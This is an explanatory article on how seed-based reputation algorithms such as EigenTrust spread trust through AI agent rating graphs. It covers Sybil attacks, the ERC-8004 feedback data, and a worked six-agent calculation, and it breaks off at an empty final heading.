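# Pre-trusted seed agents and the spread of trust through AI agent reputation graphs

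## Why some agents must be trusted in advance

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or an organisation. It can hire other agents, pay them and rate their work. A reputation system uses these ratings to compute a trust score for each agent, which others can look up before hiring it. One type of reputation system starts with a handful of agents, called seeds, that people have checked beforehand. It gives the seeds trust before counting any ratings. Trust then passes from the seeds to the agents they rate well, from those agents to the ones they rate well, and so on.

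The method is older than AI agents. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, devised it for file-sharing networks and called the seeds "pre-trusted peers". Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, applied a similar idea to web pages. Giving a few members a head start partly conflicts with the aim of an open network, and the first design goal EigenTrust lists is a system that polices itself without a central authority. The head start is still justified because identities are so easy to create.

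### One hiring decision

Suppose a small firm's purchasing agent needs someone to turn 400 scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Two agents offer to do the job for the same fee. The purchasing agent has never dealt with either and cannot test them on the real invoices without handing the invoices over. It can see only what other agents say about them.

Those statements form a reputation graph. Each agent is a point, and each rating is an arrow from the agent that gave it to the agent that received it, weighted by how favourable the rating is. A favourable rating from A to B implies nothing about B's opinion of A.

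The simplest way to use the graph is to average the ratings on the arrows that point at each candidate. Suppose the first candidate has 40 ratings with a mean of 88 out of 100, and the second has three ratings, all from real, unhappy clients, with a mean of 20. The purchasing agent correctly picks the first. Then the second candidate's operator registers 18 new agents, and each gives the candidate 100. Its average rises to 88.6 and it wins the job. With 200 new agents, the average would be 98.8. When Kamvar and colleagues described eBay's system, it added up ratings over a six-month window instead of averaging them. Adding makes the attack even easier, because every extra fake rating counts in full.

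Sybil identities are multiple identities created and run by one attacker. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for agents on the blockchain platform Ethereum, includes a function that returns an agent's average score. The specification warns that this score is open to Sybil attack unless the agent requesting it counts only reviewers it has chosen. That is sound advice, but the purchasing agent still has to know which reviewers to choose.

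A network can only partly prevent people from creating Sybil identities. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises the computer scientist John Douceur's result that, without some central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule out Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. An operator can still make identities harder to create. Traupman mentions schemes that require some computation, or a CAPTCHA, from anyone who opens an account. A fee or a computation works well enough for agents, but a CAPTCHA suits them poorly because it is designed to keep programs out. Any requirement light enough for honest newcomers is also one that an attacker can meet many times over when the jobs on offer are worth more than the expense.

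### The copying argument

A more promising fix is to give more weight to ratings from agents that have good reputations themselves. The 18 fake clients have no reputation, so their praise should count for nothing. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages on the same principle, treating a page as important if important pages link to it. But the fake clients can also rate one another, so that their reputations depend on each other's ratings. A system that has only the ratings must then find some way to distinguish this circle from a group of honest agents that rate one another.

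Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no nontrivial symmetric rule can prevent agents from gaining by creating fake identities. A symmetric rule bases scores only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the agents are. If two agents swap names, their scores swap and nothing else changes. This seems fair, and most people designing a rating system from scratch would ask for it.

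The proof uses copying. In an example network of ten agents, B has the highest score and the attacker, M, has a low score.

1. M registers ten new identities, one to stand for each agent in the network, itself included.
2. M has the new identities rate one another exactly as the originals did. If some client gave B a 95, the copy of that client gives the copy of B a 95.
3. The network now holds two graphs of identical shape, with no ratings between them. Swap every original with its copy and the picture is the same as before.
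4. A symmetric rule must therefore give each copy the score of its original. The copy of B ties with B for first place, and M owns the copy of B.

M has done no work for anybody and did not need to know the formula, only to see the ratings. The attack fails against a symmetric rule only if the rule gives every agent the same score, which makes the scores useless.

The damage also grows with the number of copies. If scores are shares of a fixed total, M gets half of all the trust with one copy of the network and 90% with nine copies.

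No symmetric rule is safe even against attackers who may add just one extra identity, according to a theorem in *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016). The impossibility therefore does not depend on copying a whole network, which may be impractical once it has a hundred thousand members. However, the theorem establishes only that each symmetric rule fails on some network, while full copying works on any network where somebody outranks the attacker. Ordinary PageRank is symmetric, so weighting raters by their own reputation does not avoid the problem.

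Real systems have more information than the pattern of ratings. They have registration dates, for example, and M's copies would all be suspiciously new. The proof would not apply to a rule that used these dates, because the rule would no longer be symmetric. It would favor older agents over newer ones, which amounts to treating early members as seeds without checking any of them. An attacker who registers early, or who waits for the copies to age, would get the same advantage.

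Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many reputation systems are vulnerable and rely on keeping their algorithms secret, avoiding high stakes, or having side information about who is malicious. Secrecy does not stop a copier, and agents that sign contracts cannot avoid high stakes. That leaves side information. A list of seeds is a simple form of it, though it identifies honest agents rather than malicious ones.

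### How seeds break the tie

In the example of M and its ten copies, suppose that people had checked one of the original agents, S, and declared it a seed. M can copy S's ratings but not S's seed status. The two halves of the network still have the same shape, but only one contains an agent that people trusted beforehand. If all trust starts at S and moves only along ratings, none can reach the copies until an agent on the honest side rates one of them well.

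Kamvar and colleagues describe the movement of trust as a walk through the network by a visitor looking for reputable agents. From each agent, the visitor moves to one that this agent has rated well, choosing more heavily rated agents more often. Occasionally the visitor jumps back to a seed and continues from there. An agent's trust score is the share of time the visitor spends at that agent in the long run. EigenTrust computes these scores with a short matrix equation, but the walk makes it easier to see what the seeds contribute.

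The jumps eventually take the visitor out of any collusion ring, a group of agents that trust only one another. Without them, a visitor who entered the ring would never leave. Where the jumps land matters just as much. PageRank's visitor jumps to any page at random, so an attacker who creates enough pages will receive most of the jumps. EigenTrust's visitor jumps only to seeds, so creating new identities attracts no jumps. In the hiring example, the visitor will follow the 18 fake clients' ratings of the second candidate only if a seed, or an agent the visitor can reach from a seed, has rated one of those clients well.

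Breaking symmetry is necessary to resist Sybil identities, but it is not sufficient. Cheng and Friedman found asymmetric rules that are sybilproof, a result that *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) later built on, but the walk with jumps is not fully sybilproof. Once an agent has earned some trust, it can direct all its ratings to Sybil identities that rate it back, and the visitor will then pass through it several times before the next jump. Loiseau lists two rules that do better. One treats ratings as pipes and scores each agent by how much flow could reach it from a chosen starting agent. Extra identities cannot raise an agent's own score under this rule, though the agent may still overtake others by cutting off the flow that reached them through it. The other rule, PathRank, prevents both kinds of manipulation. Both rules are asymmetric,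 like the walk, so they still have to privilege some agent.

This protection also disadvantages honest newcomers. A new agent that nobody in the trusted part of the network has rated scores zero, just like a Sybil identity, until somebody there risks trusting it. Kamvar and colleagues wanted newcomers to have no advantage, because otherwise an agent with a ruined reputation could drop its name and start afresh. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick had already found that a community has to distrust newcomers when names are easy to replace, and that this distrust is inefficient. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, their work shows that the inefficiency would disappear if names were free but nobody could replace the one they had, which standard cryptography can arrange. That condition is hard to meet in a network where anyone can launch another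 agent in minutes.

### Two assumptions

A list of seeds gives the purchasing agent information only about the seeds. To learn anything about the two candidates for the invoice job, it has to assume that trust remains valid when one agent passes it to another, and that assumption depends on two claims about how agents behave.

One assumption is that good agents seldom endorse bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues call the web version of this "approximate isolation" and offer it as an empirical observation. Spam pages are built to mislead search engines and contain nothing useful, so people with decent pages have little reason to link to them. They also describe two ways this fails. Spammers can post links on unmoderated message boards, so that a good site links to a bad one without its owner choosing to. They can also build a honey pot, a set of pages that offers something useful, such as copies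 of Unix documentation, but also contains hidden links to spam. When people link to the documentation, the spam benefits.

Links in the opposite direction are common and do no harm here. Spam pages often link to good pages, and an attacker's agent can give every seed a perfect rating. The visitor follows arrows only forward, so an agent gains no trust by rating a seed highly.

It is less clear how well approximate isolation carries over to AI agents. A web author can look at a page before linking to it, but an agent usually rates another after seeing only one finished job, which may have been easy.

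The other claim is that agents which serve well also rate honestly. Kamvar and colleagues say peers that are honest about the files they provide are likely to be honest in reporting their opinions of others. They present this as plausible and do not test it separately. It is quite convincing that bad service predicts dishonest ratings, since a peer that hands out fake files has every reason to praise its accomplices. But the method needs good service to predict honest ratings, and that inference is weaker. An attacker can do good work for a while and then recommend agents that do harm. An agent can also give poor ratings without meaning to, since being good at reading invoices does not make it good at judging which other agents read them well.

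The invoice job depends on both claims. Suppose a seed has hired a bookkeeping agent and rated it highly, and the bookkeeping agent has done the same for the first candidate. The purchasing agent must trust that the seed did not endorse a bad agent, and that the bookkeeping agent is as honest in its ratings as it was in its bookkeeping. If the bookkeeping agent's ratings are dishonest, the seed's care does not protect the purchasing agent.

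### From file sharing to agent networks

The two original systems used seeds for different purposes. Kamvar and colleagues were dealing with anonymous peers that answered almost any search with a decoy file. A peer could produce as many decoys as it liked, so they tried to identify the malicious peers rather than the files. The seeds were meant to break up groups of malicious peers that vouched for one another. The network's designers and first users were the natural candidates because they had little motive to damage what they had built. In simulations, the system still reduced bad downloads when up to 70% of peers belonged to one malicious group. The idea was not entirely new, and a footnote credits an earlier trust metric that worked outward from a "seed" of trusted accounts.

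Search companies employed people to find spam, but the work was slow and expensive. Because expert attention was scarce, Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed having an expert check a small set of sites and using links to extend those judgements to the rest. They report that, in experiments on 31 million sites, a good seed set of fewer than 200 sites was enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web.

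Designers of agent networks face both problems. ERC-8004 is meant to let agents find and hire one another across organisations "without pre-existing trust", which also describes the anonymous file-sharing network fairly well. There are also too many agents for people to inspect each one. The harder part is giving reputations to the reviewers as well, and the specification leaves that to systems that others are expected to build.

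In *The Trust Fabric*, Balija, Singal and colleagues (2025) model trust in Nanda, their design for a decentralised network of agents, as a weighted directed graph. They begin with a plain average of the trust that others place in an agent, then move to a variant of PageRank in which part of every score comes from a "base trust vector", a list of how much trust each agent gets in advance. They say that this makes the system more robust to Sybil attacks because it draws on the topology of the trust graph. That robustness depends on the base vector, which they allow to be either uniform or specific to the application. If it favours agents that somebody has checked, the design has seeds and the protection that comes with them, but if it is uniform, the rule is symmetric and the topology offers no defence against an attacker who can copy it.

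## What agents' ratings of one another contain

Trust spreads from the seeds only through ratings, so a score can be no better than the ratings behind it. To produce each rating, someone has to turn the outcome of a finished job into a number that an algorithm can use.

### From a finished job to a matrix entry

EigenTrust keeps a very simple record. After each dealing, the customer marks it +1 if it went well and −1 if it did not. In the file-sharing networks that Kamvar and colleagues had in mind, a −1 might mean a fake file or an interrupted download. Agent i's raw opinion of agent j is the number of satisfactory dealings minus the number of unsatisfactory ones:

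s(i, j) = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j)

If the algorithm used these differences directly, a malicious agent could report a difference of a million for its accomplice. EigenTrust therefore replaces negative differences with zero and divides each of the others by the rater's total:

c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) ÷ [sum of max(s(i, k), 0) over all agents k]

The result, c(i, j), is i's local trust in j, a share between 0 and 1. An agent's shares sum to 1 and form one row of a matrix with a column for every agent in the network. In the walk described earlier, c(i, j) is the probability that the visitor moves from i to j when it follows a rating.

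Suppose the firm's purchasing agent has hired four agents before and has never dealt with a fifth, a tax adviser.

| Agent | Good jobs | Bad jobs | Difference | Negatives cut to zero | Local trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Translator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Scheduler | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher | 1 | 6 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax adviser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

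The positive differences add up to 10, so the bookkeeper gets 8/10 of the purchasing agent's trust and the translator gets 2/10. Negative differences are set to zero because a probability cannot be negative. Dividing by the total limits each rater's influence. However many ratings the purchasing agent submits, its shares still add up to 1, so raising the translator's share lowers the bookkeeper's.

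### What the arithmetic discards

The researcher failed at six jobs out of seven, yet it gets the same zero as the tax adviser, whom the purchasing agent has never met. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this. They also suggest that a peer can avoid partners that served it badly by blending the network's trust scores with its own local trust. But the blend uses the same zeros, so the researcher scores no lower than a stranger with an equal network trust score. The purchasing agent would have to keep the raw differences between satisfactory and unsatisfactory jobs to hold the six failures against the researcher.

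The customer also cannot warn other agents about the researcher. If another customer is happy with the researcher, trust still flows to the researcher through that customer, unaffected by the six failures. However, this limit also prevents a rival from damaging an honest agent's reputation with false complaints. *NostrAgent* (2026), a design for agent identity in which one agent signs a statement of its confidence in another's abilities, allows only positive statements for this reason.

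The division also removes the difference between a strong recommendation and a weak one. Suppose another buyer has hired only the scheduler, with six good jobs and five bad. The difference of 1 is also the buyer's total, so the scheduler receives all of that buyer's trust. It would have received the same for a hundred good jobs out of a hundred. The bookkeeper, with nine good jobs out of ten, gets only 0.8 from the purchasing agent because it shares the row with the translator. Kamvar and colleagues accept this loss partly because normalised rows save them from rescaling every score at each round of the calculation, and their simulations still worked well.

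If an agent has rated nobody, its row can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing zero by zero. EigenTrust fills the row with the seed vector, p, instead. If there are two seeds with equal advance trust, the agent gives 0.5 to each. EigenTrust does the same for an agent that has hired many others and been disappointed every time, so trust in the seeds replaces that agent's complaints.

This default may matter more for agents than it did for file sharing. A specialist that reads invoices may never hire another agent, and so have none to rate. Any trust that reaches it then goes back to the seeds.

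### Delegations and payments

When one agent hands a task to another, the system can record the outcome and derive a rating from it, so agents don't have to submit ratings themselves. *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (Hori, 2026) proposes a format for such records, which identify the agent that delegated the task, the agent that did it, the type of task and the outcome. A success counts as 1.0, a partial success as 0.5, a timeout as −0.2 and a failure as −0.5. Each value halves every 90 days, and the rating is their sum. For example, a success today, a success 90 days ago and a failure today give a rating of 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0.

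These weights are lenient. An agent that recently failed six jobs out of ten would still have a positive total, 4 × 1.0 − 6 × 0.5 = 1.0, whereas EigenTrust would give it 4 − 6 = −2 and set that to zero. Hori gives no rule for normalising a negative total. In the sample record, the delegating agent verifies the outcome one second after handing over the task. Records that both parties sign count for more, which makes it harder to invent a job involving an unwilling partner, but colluding agents would sign for each other. The proposal is one author's working draft, due to expire in early November 2026.

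Payments are attractive as evidence because spending money is harder than writing praise. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) treats each payment as an endorsement and weights it by its size, its age and the reputation the payer brought from outside. Payments from wallets with no outside reputation add nothing. *TrustFlow* (2026) also gives paid delegations extra weight, for instance three times that of an ordinary interaction.

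A payment is weak evidence of good work. Many agents pay through x402, a protocol that lets a program buy an online service with a digital currency tied to the dollar. *A402* (2026) points out that x402 confirms the payment before the seller delivers the result, so the payment shows that someone bought the service but not that they were satisfied. A second purchase by the same buyer would be better evidence of satisfaction.

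A payment also does not prove that two separate parties dealt with each other. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that runs Ethereum-style programs. An intermediary covers the transaction fee, so people can manufacture payments almost for free by moving money between their own wallets. The study estimates the value of independent payments at between about $188,000 and about $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money shown to have reached a service the researchers could name. The upper figure counts all the money they could not prove came from manufactured payments, and is still only 46% of the total.

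Some systems use ratings that don't come from sales. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for a knowledge base that agents maintain together. The protocol runs EigenTrust on how often two agents agree when they review the same material, weighted by the quality of the outcome. Agreement is a doubtful measure of reliability if the agents run on the same model, since they may make the same mistakes.

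All these methods reduce a working relationship to one number. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that an agent should instead carry a portfolio of signed credentials for particular kinds of work, because a good overall reputation may not qualify it for a specific high-stakes task. A system can capture some of this detail by keeping a separate matrix for each type of task, as Hori's draft does.

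### ERC-8004's three registries

The largest public collection of ratings in these sources comes from ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard mentioned earlier. It has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file with its name, its description and the places where others can reach it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback.
- The validation registry is meant for independent checks, in which a third party might re-run a job or verify a cryptographic proof and post a result from 0 to 100.

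The rules on who may give feedback have loosened over time. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required customers to register as agents, and the agent doing the job had to authorise its customer to rate it. Every rating would therefore have run from one registered agent to another. A later text from Ethereum kept the authorisation but let any address give feedback, whether a human or an agent controlled it. The contracts now in use don't require authorisation. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that the only remaining restriction is that an agent's registered owner or operator cannot rate it. An owner can get round this by opening another wallet.

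A feedback record consists mainly of a number, up to two free-text tags and an optional link to a document with more detail. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows one from 30 January 2026, the day after the contracts went live on Ethereum. Its value is 80, it has no tags, and its comment reads, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." It mentions no job, so readers cannot tell what the 80 measures.

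### What the feedback is worth

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record they could find on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch of the contracts to 13 May 2026. They also retrieved the linked documents and looked for x402 payments. No validation registry was running on the main networks, so they could study only identity and reputation.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
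|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
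| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only 3% of the registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base have a valid registration file that declares a service. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026), a separate study of Ethereum, also describes adoption as "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

The numbers in the feedback do not share a scale, because reviewers have used the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Suppose one reviewer reports revenue of 1,600 for one agent and a quality mark of 90 for another. Dividing each by the total of 1,690 would give the first agent 95% of the reviewer's trust only because its revenue is a larger number than the other agent's mark. Reviewers also use different scales under the same tag. On Ethereum, half the values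 tagged "review" are 4 or lower and a quarter are 86 or higher. QuickNode (2026), whose explorer displays the registry, counts only values from 0 to 100 with certain tags, but a 4 out of 5 would still pass a range check as a 4 out of 100. EigenTrust avoids the problem by fixing the scale in advance at +1 and −1. Running EigenTrust on this data would first require deciding which values count as satisfactory.

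There is also little sign that reviewers had dealt with the agents they rated. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment x402 uses. This test counts payments to anyone, not just the rated agent, but it may miss customers who used a free service or paid some other way. Attaching a proof of payment does not help much either, because nobody checks it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the records that claimed such a proof, the same share as among records with no evidence.

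To find Sybil identities, researchers traced each reviewer's wallet back to the account that first funded it, and grouped wallets that shared a source. This method can group unrelated people together, such as customers who funded their wallets from the same exchange account. The larger groups' behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

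TrustAgent, a company that sells trust scores, got a much lower figure. Its *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* (2026) reports that its filter flagged only 8.8% of the records in a sample of 150 agents on Base. TrustAgent attributes the gap to weighting, because a few agents with huge numbers of fake ratings dominate any count of records, while most agents have only a couple of ordinary ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Xiong and colleagues also found that 86.8% of *agents* with feedback on Base had nothing but flagged feedback. The two filters must use different criteria to identify Sybils.

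The raw counts conflict too. TrustAgent found 374,082 records on Base in late July, of which 280,882 concerned a single agent. All the other agents together had about 93,000, fewer than the total Xiong and colleagues counted in May, when no agent had more than 1,552 records. The shares for Base are therefore less certain than their decimal places suggest.

Under the plain average, one perfect rating can raise the typical agent on Base above 90 out of 100, and it costs $0.0027 in fees. Seeds would remove much of the incentive for such fake ratings, but they would not ensure that the remaining honest ratings can carry trust from one agent to another.

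### Do agents rate agents?

OB-David (2026), in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, looked for agents' ratings of one another on Ethereum from 29 January to 9 June 2026. Such ratings were rare, and most feedback came from ordinary accounts. The network was sparse and weakly clustered. Of 34,338 agents, 95% had no client and 179 had more than one.

AI agents as well as humans can hold ordinary accounts. Ethereum's text recommends that agents give feedback from the wallet listed in their registration, but listing a wallet is optional. An algorithm that could not match a wallet to its agent would miss that agent's ratings, so OB-David may have missed some ratings by agents.

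One reader objected more broadly that if agents mostly deal with one another off the blockchain, a sparse graph may show only that few of them record their dealings there. OB-David largely agreed, pointing to Ethereum's high transaction fees and the greater activity on Base, but also acknowledged that demand for recorded collaboration might be small. The objection is a good one when judging whether agents have come to trust one another, but the sparse graph still limits a seed-based score, which can use only recorded ratings.

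Agents have so few recorded ratings of one another that trust from seeds can barely spread. Whichever agents people chose as seeds on Ethereum, trust could spread to at most the 1,652 agents with a client, under 5% of the total. It would not reach most of those either, because ERC-8004 lets people rate only registered agents. No rating points at an outside account, so trust cannot pass through one. If people made a few careful outside reviewers into seeds, trust would reach only the agents those reviewers had rated, unless those agents had rated others. The algorithm would then do little more than republish the reviewers' recommendations.

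Delegation records would supply longer paths, since Hori's format names both the hiring agent and the hired agent for every job. This requires agents to hire one another and file the records.

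## How trust spreads from the seeds

Six agents are enough to show how EigenTrust turns ratings into scores. Suppose they have hired and rated one another, and their ratings give these shares of local trust:

| Agent | Local trust |
|---|---|
| 1 (seed) | ½ to agent 2, ½ to agent 3 |
| 2 | ½ to agent 1, ½ to agent 3 |
| 3 | all to agent 4 |
| 4 | ½ to agent 3, ½ to agent 5 |
| 5 | all to agent 6 |
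| 6 | all to agent 5 |

People have checked agent 1 and made it the only seed. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are honest too. Agents 5 and 6 belong to one attacker and form a collusion ring, in which each gives all its trust to the other. The only rating from an honest agent to the ring is the one agent 4 gave agent 5, perhaps after agent 5 did a small job well. A positive rating like this, from an honest agent to an attacker's agent, is called an attack edge.

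### One round of the calculation

EigenTrust begins by setting the scores equal to the seed vector, p. With a single seed, agent 1 starts with a score of 1 and the others start with 0. The algorithm then repeats one step until the scores stop changing:

t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

Here t is the list of current scores and C is the matrix of local trust. The raised T means "transpose", which swaps the rows and columns of C. A row of C lists the trust an agent gives, so a row of Cᵀ lists the trust it receives. The restart probability, a, is the share of all trust that returns to the seeds in each round. Kamvar and colleagues say only that a is a constant below 1, and the example uses 0.2.

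For a single agent j, the step is:

new t(j) = (1 − a) × [sum of c(i, j) × t(i) over all agents i] + a × p(j)

Every agent passes 80% of its score to the agents it has rated, in proportion to its local trust in each, and the other 20% to agent 1.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
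| 2 | 0.360 | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.320 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.232 | 0.144 | 0.304 | 0.192 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.258 | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.077 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.238 | 0.095 | 0.198 | 0.161 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Final | 0.238 | 0.095 | 0.196 | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.139 |

In round 1, agent 1 sends 0.4 to agent 2 and 0.4 to agent 3, and gets 0.2 back from the restart. Trust reaches the ring in round 3, when agent 4 sends 40% of its score of 0.32, or 0.128, to agent 5.

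With so few agents, we can also find the final scores by hand. Agent 2 receives half of the 80% that agent 1 passes on, so its score is 0.4 times agent 1's. Agent 1 receives 0.2 from the restart plus 0.4 times agent 2's score. Together these give agent 1 a score of 0.2 ÷ 0.84 = 0.238 and agent 2 a score of 0.095, and the other four scores follow in the same way. In a large network, this would mean solving a system with one equation per agent. Repeating the step takes less computation, because each round needs only one multiplication per rating.

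Although the seed rated only honest agents, the ring ends up with 0.314 of all the trust, because trust that enters it circulates between its two members until the restart removes it. Agent 5 outranks two honest agents, 2 and 4, and agent 6 also outranks agent 2.

The formula fails without the transpose, which is easy to leave out. Balija and colleagues give an equation of the same form for trust among AI agents, but as printed it multiplies the scores by the row-normalised matrix without transposing it. Each agent's score would then come from the scores of the agents it rates, so an attacker could raise its own score by giving every seed a perfect rating. This is probably a slip in notation, since they describe the equation as a variant of PageRank, but a developer who copied it would build a system with this flaw.

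### Three uses of the seed vector

EigenTrust uses the seed vector as a starting point, as a default for agents without ratings, and as the destination of the restart.

The starting scores affect how long the calculation takes, but not the final scores. Kamvar and colleagues say that when there are malicious peers, starting from the seeds is generally faster than starting with equal scores. In the six-agent network, however, it takes 26 rounds from the seed to bring every score within 0.0005 of its final value, but only 20 rounds from equal scores.

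The default changes the scores. Suppose a seventh agent joins the network and rates nobody, and agent 1 now divides its trust equally among agents 2, 3 and 7. Agent 7 scores 0.078, and the trust it would have passed on returns to agent 1, whose score rises from 0.238 to 0.294.

Search engines have handled pages with no outgoing links in other ways. According to *A Survey on PageRank Computing* (Berkhin, 2005), the most widely used method treats such a page as if it linked to every page on the web. In an agent network, that would send some trust to every Sybil identity an attacker had registered. Another method has the page link to itself. *Efficient Algorithms for Personalized PageRank Computation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the choice among common methods changes the scores only slightly and doesn't change the ranking.

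The seven-agent network is a counterexample. If agent 7 rated no one else and gave all its trust to itself, it would score 0.299, well above the seed's 0.224. Berkhin notes that the researchers who advocated self-links also adjusted the scores afterwards. Without such an adjustment, agents would raise their scores by withholding ratings.

The restart has the largest effect. Kamvar and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to editing every agent's ratings so that each agent gives at least a share *a* of its trust to the seeds. Agent 6 gives all its trust to agent 5, but the algorithm treats it as giving 80% to agent 5 and 20% to agent 1, and the attacker cannot prevent this.

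If a were 0, the ring would eventually hold all the trust, and the calculation would not settle because agents 5 and 6 would keep swapping shares of one third and two thirds in every round. Berkhin describes the same kind of oscillation in a network of two pages that link only to each other.

### Trust as a sum over paths

The final scores satisfy t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p, with the same t on both sides. Replacing the t on the right with the whole right-hand side gives:

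t = a·p + a(1 − a)Cᵀp + (1 − a)²(Cᵀ)²t

Repeating the substitution adds more terms in p, while the leftover term in t shrinks towards zero because each substitution multiplies it by another 1 − a. What remains is an infinite sum:

t = a Σ (1 − a)ᵏ(Cᵀ)ᵏp, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The expression (Cᵀ)ᵏp shows where the seeds' trust would be after following exactly k ratings. An agent's score therefore adds up the trust that reaches it along paths of every length, and each extra rating on a path multiplies the contribution by 1 − a. This is where agent 4's score comes from:

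| Ratings on the path | Paths from agent 1 to agent 4 | Share of trust that takes them | Weight, a(1 − a)ᵏ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1→3→4 | 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 1→2→3→4 | 0.25 | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 1→3→4→3→4 and 1→2→1→3→4 | 0.375 | 0.082 | 0.031 |
| 5 or more | all longer paths | | | 0.037 |

The total, before rounding, is 0.157, and the most direct path supplies about two fifths of it. Paths can visit the same agent more than once, so agents 3 and 4 raise each other's scores by exchanging favourable ratings, just as the two members of the ring do. Nothing in the formula distinguishes the honest pair from the dishonest one.

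Yang and colleagues describe an equivalent walk in which the visitor eventually stops, rather than jumping back to a seed from time to time as in the earlier sections. The visitor starts at a seed and, before each move, has a probability a of stopping for good. An agent's score is the probability that the visitor stops there. If the visitor starts at agent 1 and a is 20%, it stops at agent 4 about 16% of the time and somewhere in the ring about 31% of the time.

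Every term in the sum contains p, which is why an agent scores exactly zero if no path reaches it from a seed.

### Why the scores settle

To see why repeating the step works, compare the current scores with the final ones. Both follow the same rule, so subtracting one from the other cancels the seed term:

final − new = (1 − a)Cᵀ(final − old)

Multiplying by Cᵀ moves the errors between agents. Each agent's local trust sums to 1, so this cannot increase the errors' total size, and it may reduce it if an overestimate and an underestimate reach the same agent and partly cancel out. Multiplying by 1 − a then shrinks the remaining error, so with a = 0.2, the total error after each round is at most 80% of the previous total. *PageRank beyond the Web* (Gleich, 2014) shows that when the calculation starts from the seed vector, the total error after k rounds is at most 2(1 − a)ᵏ.

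If every score starts at zero, each round adds the trust from paths one rating longer. Gleich shows that the share of trust still missing after k rounds is exactly (1 − a)ᵏ. With a = 0.2, about 11% is missing after ten rounds.

A larger network makes each round longer but does not increase the number of rounds. Berkhin estimates that number as the logarithm of the acceptable error divided by the logarithm of 1 − a, which gives about 31 rounds for an error of 0.001 and a = 0.2. Gleich wrote in 2014 that a laptop could efficiently handle a network with fewer than 10 million links. The 122,798 feedback records that researchers collected from ERC-8004 on Base are about 1.2% of that.

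Kamvar and colleagues report even faster convergence in a simulated network of 1,000 peers, where the scores stopped changing significantly after fewer than ten rounds. They do not give the value of a, so this result cannot be compared with the guarantee. They judged convergence from a graph of the total change per round, on a scale from 0 to 1.4. A total change of 0.01 would hardly show there, though it is ten times the average peer's score. The result is good evidence that most of the trust quickly gets close to its final place, but weaker evidence that peers with similar scores are already in the right order.

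Stopping the calculation early can change the agents' ranking. In the six-agent network, the scores of agents 1 to 4 are all within 0.004 of their final values after ten rounds, but agent 5's is still 0.017 too low. Agent 5's score in rounds 5 to 10 is 0.179, 0.122, 0.191, 0.145, 0.189 and 0.157. It rises and falls because the ring's two members keep passing trust back and forth. Stopping at round 10 would rank agent 4 above agent 5, the reverse of their final order. EigenTrust stops when the change between two rounds falls below a chosen limit, but by Gleich's bound, the remaining error can be up to 1/a times that change, or five times when a = 0.2.

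Newer designs for AI agents keep the same guarantee. *TrustFlow* proves it for a system that gives each agent a list of numbers instead of a single score. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, state the bound for a version of EigenTrust that runs separately on each type of task. They add that the restart ensures only that the scores settle, and that how well the scores reflect actual trustworthiness depends on the ratings. In the six-agent network, for example, the calculation reliably converges to a ranking that puts an attacker's agent above two honest ones.

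### What a score of 0.174 means

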